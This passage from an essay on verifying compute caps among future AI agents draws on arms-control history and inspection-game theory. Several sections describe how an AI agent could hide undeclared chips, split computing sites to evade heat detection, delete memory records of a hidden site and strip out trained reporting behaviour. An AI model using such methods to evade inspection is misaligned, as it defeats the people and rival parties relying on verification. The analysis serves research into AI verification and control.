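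Outsiders could assess the physical evidence of Iraq's substation for themselves, but a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, so in the other country they depended almost entirely on the defectors. In both countries, thousands of people kept the secret for about a decade or longer, and the most important informants left when the state was losing a war or starting to collapse.

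### Files, idle chips and running machines

An AI agent could leave three kinds of things out of its declaration. The smallest is information, such as designs, software and model weights. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. Without the key, nobody can distinguish an encrypted file from random data, so searching for such files is close to hopeless. A file of an AI agent's own weights is also a spare copy of the agent, which it could start up on any suitable machine. A cap on stored information would be impossible to check, so a treaty has to limit the machines that would use it.

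Idle hardware is bulkier, but a chip with no power gives off no heat or signals. Iraq's magnets weighed more than 50 tons each and showed up in photographs when crews moved them, while a crate of chips fits in a delivery van. Searchers would do better to trace where chips came from than to look for where they are now. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

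Machines are easiest to find while they are running because they need power, supplies and cooling. An agent that wants an advantage from hidden chips eventually has to switch them on, but it might wait until the day it openly breaks the agreement.

### The heat of a hidden computing site

An agent running 10,000 undeclared Nvidia H100 chips would draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which would turn into heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) calls waste heat an inevitable consequence of converting energy, so disguising the site would not remove it. The chips would fit in a building covering about 2,000 square metres, which would have to shed 5,000 watts per square metre. That is more than three times the intensity of sunlight above the atmosphere, which *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives as about 1,370 watts per square metre.

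The agent can choose where the heat goes:

- Evaporating water in cooling towers would take about 4 litres a second, or 360 tonnes a day, and produce a visible plume in cool weather.
- A river carrying 1,000 tonnes of water a second would warm by only about 0.002°C once the heat had mixed in, though the water at the outlet would be noticeably warmer.
- Underground, a year's heat would warm a cube of rock 240 metres on each side by about 10°C. Heat spreads only a few metres through rock in a year, so the agent would have to drill pipes throughout the cube.

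An agent with access to a large river, or willing to spend time drilling, could therefore hide 10 megawatts fairly well. Splitting the site into smaller ones is a cheaper way to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling needs of sites of different sizes with the cooling equipment on ordinary buildings in the United States.

| Chips on site | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
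|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Little: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor condensers on a 12-metre container | Not at all: 43 per cent of commercial buildings have similar units |

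An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a detection threshold, but the result is consistent with the table. Power records are also poor at revealing small sites, since millions of ordinary businesses use about 100 kilowatts. A site could stay out of those records by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the American navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more.

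As computing hardware becomes more efficient, its heat becomes easier to hide. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, the 10-megawatt site could deliver the same computing power with about 1 megawatt after five years and less than 100 kilowatts after ten. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a lower limit on this heat in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

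Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. The 10,000 H100s perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second, so each operation uses about 10⁻¹² joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on *N*-bit numbers erases between *N* and *N* log *N* bits. For 16-bit numbers the higher figure is 64 bits, and erasing them takes at least about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At that limit the site would give off about 2 watts of heat instead of 10 million.

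Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Much of the energy in today's computers goes into moving data. Fetching a bit from memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, over 30 times as much as a 16-bit calculation, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). The human brain is a more realistic benchmark, though estimates of its computing power are very rough. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* puts it at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts. Hardware that efficient would run the hidden site on 10 kilowatts, roughly what a few large houses use on a busy evening. Landauer's floor applies only to computations that discard information. Reversible computations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs, could in principle go below it, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains.

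### Machines that build machines

Factories have less room for this kind of improvement, because breaking and forming chemical bonds takes energy whatever the design. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses this to estimate how visible microscopic robots would be if they converted living matter into copies of themselves. Freitas assumed that they would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they processed. The fastest plausible robots could consume the biosphere in about three hours, but their heat would be detected almost immediately. Robots that warmed the planet by no more than about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months.

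The same trade-off between speed and visibility would apply to an agent's secret factories. Using Freitas's energy figure, making 1,000 tonnes of machinery in a year takes about 3 megawatts, compared with 165 megawatts to make it in a week and more than 1,100 megawatts to make it in a day. An agent can therefore build secretly only if it builds slowly. This physical constraint makes a cap on growth easier to verify, and a cap on computing has no equivalent.

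McCluskey objected that hostile machines don't have to convert everything they destroy, so they might spread ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit suggests. He also doubted that detection was the hardest part of the defence. An email from the same debate, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, proposed scattering the seeds widely before they start to grow, so that they cause no noticeable global warming until growth is well under way. That would work for factories too. A thousand 3-kilowatt workshops would give off as much heat as one 3-megawatt plant, but no single workshop would look odd. But the agent would have to supply and coordinate all the workshops, and each delivery would be another chance for someone to notice.

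### What proposals for states could find

Researchers have proposed ways for governments to check limits on AI, and all of them treat hidden machines as a separate problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

1. security features built into the chips, which could make them refuse forbidden work;
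2. devices that tap the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals, for comparison with what the owner declares;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence services.

Taps and sensors need access to the machines, so they offer little help against a site nobody knows about. Chips that cannot run without approval would be useless to a secret site, but only if inspectors controlled the factories that made them and had found the older chips without this feature. Beyond these measures, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on people who might reveal the site. It treats satellite images as a supplement because an owner could build underground or underwater, but such a project would need specialist contractors, who might talk. The paper also counts the people credited with building well-known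 AI systems, from 287 for GPT-4 to 1,254 for Gemini, to indicate how many could leak. However, a large staff does not guarantee a leak, since Iraq kept its secret with more than 20 times as many people as worked on Gemini.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow the chips from the factory, because a state could fairly easily hide a cluster of 5,000, which needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Fewer than 20 factories can make the chips, so inspectors could count the chips there, then use cameras and visits to make sure none left their declared sites. Inspectors could also roughly locate a newer chip by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Like attestation, this location check fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key.

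*How to Catch a GPU* divides the task into keeping monitored machines within the rules, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They think searchers could still find most sites of 10,000 H100s that nobody is trying to conceal, but they cannot rule out that a determined actor could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000, though 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

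Agents that distrust each other's declarations may be safer with a high cap than a low one, because hidden holdings that would make a low cap worthless can be tolerable under a high one. An undetected site of 10,000 H100s would hold 625 times the 16-chip allowance that Scher and colleagues propose, but if two agents each kept a million monitored chips, the same site would add only 1 per cent to its owner's total.

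All three proposals assume that the opponents are human organisations, perhaps with AI tools. Scher and Thiergart ask what happens when AI systems are at least as capable as human experts. In the most dangerous category of attack that security researchers currently use, about 1,000 skilled people spend years and up to $1 billion on a single target. With such AI systems, a top-priority operation might have 100,000 expert workers. Hardware defences are slow to replace, and new mathematics or machines might break the cryptography. AI could also strengthen the checks, unless the AI system guarding them chose to sabotage them. Scher and Thiergart conclude that trying to design methods now that would withstand superhuman systems is probably futile, and that new ones will be needed. Their conclusion concerns defences that humans can design today, and does not settle whether the searcher or the hider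 would have the advantage once both were superhuman.

### Whether hiding beats searching

One argument that concealment can succeed is that the hider needs only one good site, while the searcher has to check every plausible one. The hider can also test its site with the best available sensors and improve the disguise until they detect nothing unusual. Legitimate activity provides cover, as civilian research did for Biopreparat, and a searcher who relies on sensors can be fed false evidence. For example, when inspectors demanded to see a convoy they had photographed, Iraq assembled a different one and let them spend two days documenting it.

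The hider has to get everything right at once. A hidden factory needs materials, transport and electricity, and its suppliers keep records that have to agree with one another. If the hider alters only the factory's records, they will no longer match the mine's. If several agents watch, the hider has to fool all of them. Ten watchers using independent methods, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding a site, would together find it 65 per cent of the time. But watchers often share blind spots. According to Davis and Kay, intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked calutrons, so having many watchers helped much less than it seemed to.

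The parties can also make hiding harder by agreeing in advance on where facilities may be built. For example, they could confine all heavy industry and computing to a few declared zones and ban anything above 100 kilowatts elsewhere. Searchers would then not need to work out what a warm building outside the zones was for, because using more than 100 kilowatts there would itself be a violation. States cannot easily do this because they have hospitals and supermarkets everywhere. Agents on an otherwise empty moon could, but agents on Earth could still hide their holdings among the buildings that billions of humans use.

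Greater intelligence on both sides could favor those hiding computing but also those searching for factories. Suppose searchers can find any site that gives off more than 10 megawatts. If their methods become *s* times more sensitive while chips become *e* times more efficient, the amount of computing that can be hidden changes by a factor of *e*/*s*. Over ten years at the present rate of improvement, *e* is about 110, so searchers would have to find sites of about 90 kilowatts just to keep up. In principle *e* could reach about 5 million. Sensors cannot gain that much in practice, because below a few kilowatts a site's heat cannot be distinguished from that of ordinary houses. For factories, the energy that chemical reactions require keeps *e* much smaller, and better sensors and analysis might well outpace it.

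This simple model leaves out the supply of chips. Someone has to make a hidden chip, however little power it draws, and the most efficient chips would need the most advanced factories. Tracking production would therefore still work until an agent could make good chips in a garage-sized factory, which superhuman agents might learn to do. The model suggests that superhuman intelligence would make factories harder to hide and computing easier to hide, although no experiment has tested this.

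An agent far more capable than its rival sees more of the rival's territory and hides more in its own. The weaker agent might ask for safeguards that work even if its rival is cleverer, such as moving all the rival's industry to a few places with a single power supply, or it might pool its observations with other weak agents. The stronger side can still be deceived. Iraq hid its nuclear programme from far richer countries partly because their analysts expected a competent opponent to choose a modern method. A superhuman agent could make a similar mistake about a weaker one, though probably not for as long.

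### Without defectors

Pasechnik and the Iraqi engineer had interests of their own that they served by leaving. An agent made of a million copies with the same goal may have nobody like them, because any copy that learns about a hidden site would also want it to stay hidden. Three of the six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rely on people, and the paper predicts that those layers will weaken as AI takes over engineering work.

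It mentions training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report any they see as a possible replacement. In its example, which concerns states, humans would have to remove that training secretly and might themselves be reported. An agent that controls its own training could remove it without telling anyone. Rivals might instead insist on installing their own reporting programs in each other's systems, but the owner of each system would give the program only work that didn't involve the secret.

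An agent's memory is a more promising source of evidence. A human official can lie about what they know, but an inspector who could read an agent's memory might search it for any trace of undeclared sites. A rival that obtained a copy of the agent could question it indefinitely, in as many separate runs as it liked. The agent could defend against this as Vector did, by setting up a hidden site, giving it instructions to act on a certain date, and then deleting every record of it from the machines it declares. The copies that inspectors examined would then have no knowledge of the site. Inspectors could catch this only if they had logs from before the deletion, so the agents would have to start keeping tamper-resistant logs before either had a reason to hide anything.

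Humans might still be useful informants while agents depend on their labor. A Yugoslav company built Tarmiya to Iraqi specifications. An agent without robots would likewise need builders, drivers and electricians, any of whom could notice that a warehouse uses too much power. These informants would disappear as agents automated their own construction.

States have usually learned about the worst violations from defectors. Superhuman AI agents would instead have to rely on controlling chip production, watching for fast industrial growth and reading each other's memories. They would probably also have to set caps high enough that undeclared holdings could not decide a war.

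## How much inspection deters cheating

No search can guarantee finding every hidden factory, but inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to detect it, as long as the chance of getting caught makes cheating not worth the risk. Since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on the problem, game theorists have studied how high that chance must be. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which one player checks whether another is keeping to agreed rules that the other may want to break. The inspecting player usually has too few resources to check everything.

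### The deterrence threshold

Compared with complying with the treaty, a party that cheats gains *G* if inspectors miss the violation and loses *F* if they catch it. If they catch it with probability *p*, cheating brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* on average. Complying is better when this is negative, which happens when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *F*).

With *G* = 10 and *F* = 90, inspectors deter cheating if they would catch it more than 10 per cent of the time. If *G* rises to 1,000, for a violation that could win everything, and *F* stays at 90, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. Heavier punishment would lower it, but no party can lose more than it has, and *F* would have to reach 9,000 to bring the threshold back to 10 per cent.

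Arms control officials have often objected that such models treat states as likely cheats even after those states have ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### How many sites to visit

Suppose a party declares 100 sites, five of them contain a violation, and inspectors visit 45 at random. The chance that the first site is clean is 95/100, the chance that the second is also clean is 94/99, and so on for 45 factors. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

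(55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.046.

The inspectors therefore find at least one bad site about 95 per cent of the time. If the party puts the whole violation in one site, inspectors making the same 45 visits find it only 45 per cent of the time, and they need 95 visits to reach 95 per cent. The table gives the smallest number of visits that meets each deterrence threshold.

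| Where the violation is | Visits needed when *G* = 10 | Visits needed when *G* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sites out of 100 | 3 | 39 |
| One site out of 100 | 11 | 92 |

If the number of bad sites stays the same, the number of visits needed to find one grows in proportion to the length of the site list. Finding at least one of five bad sites among 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 450 visits. If 50 of the 1,000 were bad, it would take fewer than 60. Inspectors don't get this reduction when a cheater needs only one bad site.

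The IAEA chooses a probability of finding at least one defective item when a state has taken a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, and calculates the sample size with an approximate formula. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact formula gives a sample at most three items smaller in all the cases that matter for the agency's inspections. The model in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* assumes the operator takes all the material from as few items as possible, since that leaves the fewest defective items to find.

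A treaty between AI agents could use the same idea in reverse by limiting how much each site may hold. If a decisive violation needs 20 units of extra computing and the power line to each site can support only one extra unit, the cheater must use 20 sites. If there are 100 sites in total, 13 random visits would find at least one of those 20 more than 95 per cent of the time.

All of this applies only to listed sites. Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, one of the earliest studies, that a party might tamper with the set from which inspectors draw their sample.

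The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation at a site they visit. If they miss it on one visit in ten, visiting all 100 sites once finds a single bad site only 90 per cent of the time, which is below the 92 per cent threshold. Better instruments reduce the number of visits required. When *G* is 10, inspectors who always recognise a violation must visit each site a little over 10 per cent of the time, and inspectors who recognise half of them must visit twice as often. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, which studies agreements that no third party enforces, Wittman (1989) describes a related paradox of information, in which the parties use verification technology less often as it improves.

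### False alarms

Inspectors also sometimes accuse honest parties. Suppose 1 per cent of parties cheat, and a test catches 95 per cent of cheats but also flags 5 per cent of honest parties. Out of 10,000 parties, the test flags 95 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest parties. Only 95 of the 590 flagged parties, or about 16 per cent, are cheats.

A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to another visit. If alarms lead to attacks on the suspect's data centres, about five attacks in six hit a party that kept the treaty. An honest agent that knows this has a reason to arm itself against a mistaken attack, so a careless response to alarms can bring back the security dilemma that the treaty was meant to ease.

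If the tests' errors are independent, a second alarm raises the probability that the party is cheating to about 78 per cent, and a third raises it to almost 99 per cent. But errors often have a common cause. An honest site with an odd power supply, for example, may set off the same sensor every time, so the second test should measure something else.

The share of cheats is not fixed at 1 per cent either, because it depends on how well inspections deter cheating. *Inspector Leadership* (1996) notes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. If better inspections cut the share of cheats to 0.1 per cent, only about 2 per cent of the parties flagged by the same test would be guilty. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill applied this kind of reasoning to American officials' desire for unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. An alarm from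 a reliable system deserves more trust, but the other side would probably not have dared to cheat against such a system. A verification system can therefore give more ambiguous evidence and still be better at preventing violations and avoiding false alarms.

False alarms also make honesty less attractive. Let *α* be the chance that inspectors wrongly flag an honest party, and *L* the party's loss when that happens. Compliance now brings −*αL* on average instead of zero, and the threshold becomes (*G* + *αL*)/(*G* + *F*). With *G* = 10, *F* = 90, *α* = 0.05 and *L* = 40, inspectors have to catch cheats 12 per cent of the time instead of 10. If the other parties attack anyone they suspect, *L* is the loss of everything, and the threshold rises much more. If inspectors flag honest parties and cheats equally often, and both are punished equally, inspection gives a party no reason to comply.

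### Announcing the plan

An inspector benefits from hiding when it will visit, but not from hiding how often. To see why, suppose the inspector loses 1 for each visit, 20 for a violation it catches, because the treaty has failed, and 50 for a violation it misses. A visit always exposes a violation, and for the inspected party, *G* is 10 and *F* is 90.

If the party is certain to comply, the inspector saves money by staying at home. But if the inspector stays at home, the party cheats, and the inspector then wants to visit. In the only stable outcome, both sides act at random. The inspector visits 10 per cent of the time, and the party cheats one time in 30, which is just enough to make a visit worth its cost. The inspector loses about 1.7 on average.

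If the inspector instead announces that it will visit slightly more than 10 per cent of the time, and the party believes it, the party expects to lose by cheating and so complies every time. The inspector then loses only the cost of its visits, about 0.1 on average, although it visits about as often as before. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) bases this solution on the inspector's ability to publish its plan, while a party that has promised to comply cannot openly threaten to break its promise. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the idea to inspections with false alarms and reports that several international safeguards systems notify states of their procedures in advance.

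The party has to believe the announcement, but it has reason to doubt it. Once the party complies, every visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector is tempted to skip some. If a test can give false alarms, the inspector is similarly tempted to ignore the results, since every alarm must be false if everyone complies. Maschler's remedy is to have a device like a roulette wheel decide, with a known probability, whether to inspect.

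Two AI agents could build such a wheel without trusting each other:

1. The inspector chooses a long secret number and sends its fingerprint, which commits it to that number without revealing it.
2. The inspected party replies with a number of its own.
3. An agreed rule turns the two numbers into a schedule of visits. Neither side can steer the result, and only the inspector can work it out.
4. At the end of the year the inspector reveals its number, and the other side checks that every scheduled visit took place.

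The last step exposes a skipped visit only after the year has ended. Agents that could read each other's code might detect in advance that another agent intends to skip a visit.

A fixed quota of visits weakens the announcement. In Dresher's model, the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspected party can count them. Von Stengel (2014) solves this model exactly in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Suppose there are three months, one visit and, for simplicity, a penalty equal to the gain. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability one quarter, in the second with probability one quarter and in the third with probability one half. If the inspector announces these probabilities, the party complies until the visit and then cheats safely in a later month. Only a visit in the last month leaves it no opportunity, so it still expects to gain half of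 *G*.

New START's 18 inspections a year had this weakness in principle, because a side that had received all 18 knew that no more would come until the next year. Von Stengel mentions a possible alternative in which the treaty fixes the frequency of inspections and a public random device decides when they happen. If the device calls for a visit with a probability slightly above one in ten each month, whatever has happened before, cheating has a negative expected payoff in every month when *G* is 10 and *F* is 90. This requires only about 1.2 visits a year on average, though some years would have none and others several.

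Predictable inspections can fall short of the theory, as ticket checks in Munich may have done. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In Avenhaus's model, fines should cover the cost exactly. The frequency of checks was close to the rate recommended in the model, so Avenhaus suspected that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

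### Stronger inspectors and larger prizes

Human inspection is scarce. The IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of two or three for each, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Instead of sampling, an AI agent could keep a copy of itself at every declared site all year, if it had the computing power to run the copies and the other party let them in.

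Detection would then depend on whether the copies recognise what they see. If each visit misses one violation in ten and the errors are independent, two visits will find a violation 99 per cent of the time. But identical copies make the same mistakes, so a cheater that has rehearsed its disguise against a model of one copy could probably fool them all. Inspectors from several agents, with different designs and instruments, would be harder to rehearse against than a thousand copies of one inspector.

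An agent may also gain more by cheating than any state could by breaking a treaty, though how much depends on the agent's goal. Suppose ten agents each hold a tenth of all resources, a successful cheat takes everything, and a cheat that is caught loses its tenth. For an agent that wants as many resources as possible, *G* is nine tenths and *F* is one tenth, so the threshold is 90 per cent. The archive-keeper cares only whether its archive lasts. If the archive has a 99 per cent chance of surviving under the treaty, successful cheating can add only 1 percentage point, while getting caught would take away 99, so the threshold is 1 per cent. If the archive's chance under the treaty were only 60 per cent, the threshold would be 40 per cent. A treaty that makes its parties safer therefore needs less inspection to hold, at least among agents with bounded goals.

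Inspectors may not know which kind of agent they face. The basic model assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and the probability of detection. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) aims to relax this assumption. If an inspector cannot tell an archive-keeper from an agent that wants everything, it has to plan for the agent that wants everything.

The model also has one inspected party and one inspector, which wants only compliance. In a pact among agents, each would be both inspector and inspected, and an inspector might invent an alarm to justify an attack it already wanted to make. The risk of cheating also grows with the number of agents. If each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of cheating in any year, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is 63 per cent. *F* is a real loss only if the others catch the cheating while they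 can still stop it.

At listed sites, a shortage of inspectors would be less of a problem for AI agents than for humans. Making each inspection skilled enough would be harder, because deterring a violation that could win everything requires an error rate of no more than about 8 per cent, and the party hiding the violation may be as clever as the inspector.

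## Inspecting without exposing the party inspected

An inspector skilled enough to catch a clever violation will also notice much that the treaty does not cover, so a party may refuse inspection even if it has kept to every limit. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off, because the inspection needed to prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy needs to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement could save rivals part of what they spend on arms, about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016.

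### The conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. They share a disputed prize over an endless series of periods, and each values a payoff in the next period at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. Each period runs as follows.

1. A either acts against B, which ends the game in costly conflict, or offers a division of the prize. The action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
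2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly spend *k* on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and then everyone sees the new arms.
4. If the attempt fails, A still learns of it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open.

In a deal, A offers B a larger share for as long as A sees no cheating. B has no reason to cheat if

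*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

*S* is the value that the deal saves, *W* is what B can expect once it has new arms, and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses. The left side is what B expects to lose from one secret attempt, because the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or if A detects a failed one. The right side is what B expects to gain. The condition sets a minimum for *τ*. If A's satellites and spies can reach that minimum on their own, B can stay closed to inspectors.

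Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, and a second condition applies. Let *W*ₐ be what A expects from attacking B after seeing inside. A deal then also requires

1 + *δW*ₐ − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*).

The left side is what A could get by attacking B while B is open to inspection, plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The right side is the value of the whole prize. If the left side is larger, no division of the prize satisfies both A and B.

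Suppose the prize is worth 10. A war would give A 4 and B 3 and destroy the rest, and new arms would raise B's expected payoff from war to 6. Each attempt to build them reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten, and *δ* is 0.9. For a deal to hold, A has to detect at least 29 per cent of failed attempts and must expect no more than about 6.8 from attacking B once B is open to inspection. Inspections that catch 30 per cent and raise A's expected payoff from war to 5 would support a deal. If the only inspections that catch 30 per cent raise that payoff to 8, there is no deal, although both sides would gain from one.

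In the model, a deal is always possible when inspection reveals nothing useful in a war, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can let inspectors watch as closely as A needs. The problem is therefore that A cannot promise not to exploit what it sees. Coe and Vaynman also prove that, without a deal, B stays closed even when everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a war. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a party is hiding something forbidden.

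### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the UN's inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, it resisted most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to see the office because it helped hide the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials worry that the latest inspection request could endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

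This is the clearest case of the trade-off because the recordings show the motive as well as the refusal. It is less certain that a deal would have followed without the trade-off, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States wanted Saddam gone.

Between the world wars, France would not limit armies and air forces without inspections, and Britain would not accept inspections because its arms stocks had run low. Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and ministers feared that French inspectors would discover how little the guarantee was worth. But the powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count from outside.

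The trade-off between inspection and secrecy eased for the superpowers during the 1980s. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles (1980–83), the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round (1985–87), the United States asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how other missiles worked. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

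Coe and Vaynman note that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and three chosen cases cannot show how often the trade-off blocks a deal. Officials' warnings about espionage are also imperfect evidence, since by the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals resisted inspection mainly to cover up bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, adds that rivals must first want a deal. He thinks that today's great powers do not see going without one as harmful enough, and that each fears looking too eager.

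### When rivals do reach agreements

In the case of the INF Treaty, the trade-off alone does not explain why Soviet fears of inspection faded soon after a new leader took power. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that arms control agreements become more likely when political upheaval makes states less certain about a rival. By her definition, uncertainty is greatest when a state thinks its rival is equally likely to have strong or weak reasons to cheat. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713.

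Uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that had trusted each other informally begin to hedge, and sign agreements with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that had expected each other to cheat begin to think a treaty might work, and risk signing one if it includes intrusive inspections. Vaynman (2014) tested this in a dissertation on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes.

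The trade-off in the earlier account determines which inspections rivals will tolerate, and this account adds that uncertainty determines whether they think any inspection is worth trying. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to an election or cabinet reshuffle might be a large retraining or the launch of a successor, which would make other agents less sure of its goals. Vaynman's data cannot show whether those agents would respond with an offer.

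### What an open agent would give away

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the trade-off between transparency and security is worst when the thing to be inspected is kept near other secrets. Inspectors in a missile factory might learn about other missiles, while inspectors with full access to an AI agent's machines would have access to the agent itself.

A rival that copied an agent's weights could run the copy in private and test lies on it until one worked. It could rehearse a crisis thousands of times and learn how the agent reacts to each move. It could also search for inputs that make the agent malfunction, as researchers already do with neural networks whose weights they have. Fixing a weakness in its weights would be harder for the agent than replacing codes read by a spy is for a state, because the agent would have to alter itself and might not know where.

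Access would also reveal what terms the agent would accept. In Goldstein's bargaining example, both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than go to war. If B learns that A would settle for anything above 0.4, B can offer 0.41 and refuse to move. States have this problem too, and American codebreakers read Japan's instructions to its negotiators during the Washington naval talks. But an intercepted telegram reveals only a state's position at the time, while access to A's weights would let B learn how A would respond to any offer.

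The trade-off is therefore much worse for code than for anything states have inspected. For chips and power supplies, it looks similar to the one states have faced, since counting machines reveals where they are but little about what they compute.

### Negotiators in a closed arena

The programmer George Hotz raised this difficulty in August 2023, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky held that superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Hotz says he is 99 per cent sure that two complex systems with limited time could not. He accepts that cooperation by proof works for a special class of simple programs but doubts that practical AI agents could prove such things about each other. He adds that source code is the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with.

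A reply in the LessWrong thread *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* suggests that agents could negotiate without showing themselves. Each could write a separate program to negotiate for it, and the programs would read each other inside a closed arena that reveals only the verdict. Each agent would want its negotiator to be easy to analyse, because the other negotiator would otherwise refuse to cooperate. The agent itself could remain as unreadable as it liked, so the reply addresses both Hotz's doubt about proofs and his worry about secrecy.

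Another participant objected that each agent would send a negotiator that knew nothing of its owner's real plans, win concessions and break the deal later. The defender of the arena answered that whether owners respect the verdict is a separate question. It is, but a cap depends on owners respecting the verdict. The arena is still useful because it hides what each side would have accepted. Making the verdict binding would require something like Dai's construction service, in which the agreed program controls the agents' resources.

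The arena also has to run on somebody's computer. One participant suggested a timing test. A writes a program that takes 10 seconds on a particular chip and at least 20 on the fastest known simulator of that chip. If B's machine replies after 10.5 seconds, the program is probably running on the real chip, unless B has secretly built altered chips or a faster simulator. A superhuman B could plausibly do either.

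### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Arms controllers first tried to protect secrets with information barriers, like the one in the Trilateral Initiative's instrument. The secret data still exist inside such a device, so either side could abuse it, according to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a measurement that never records the secret. It uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

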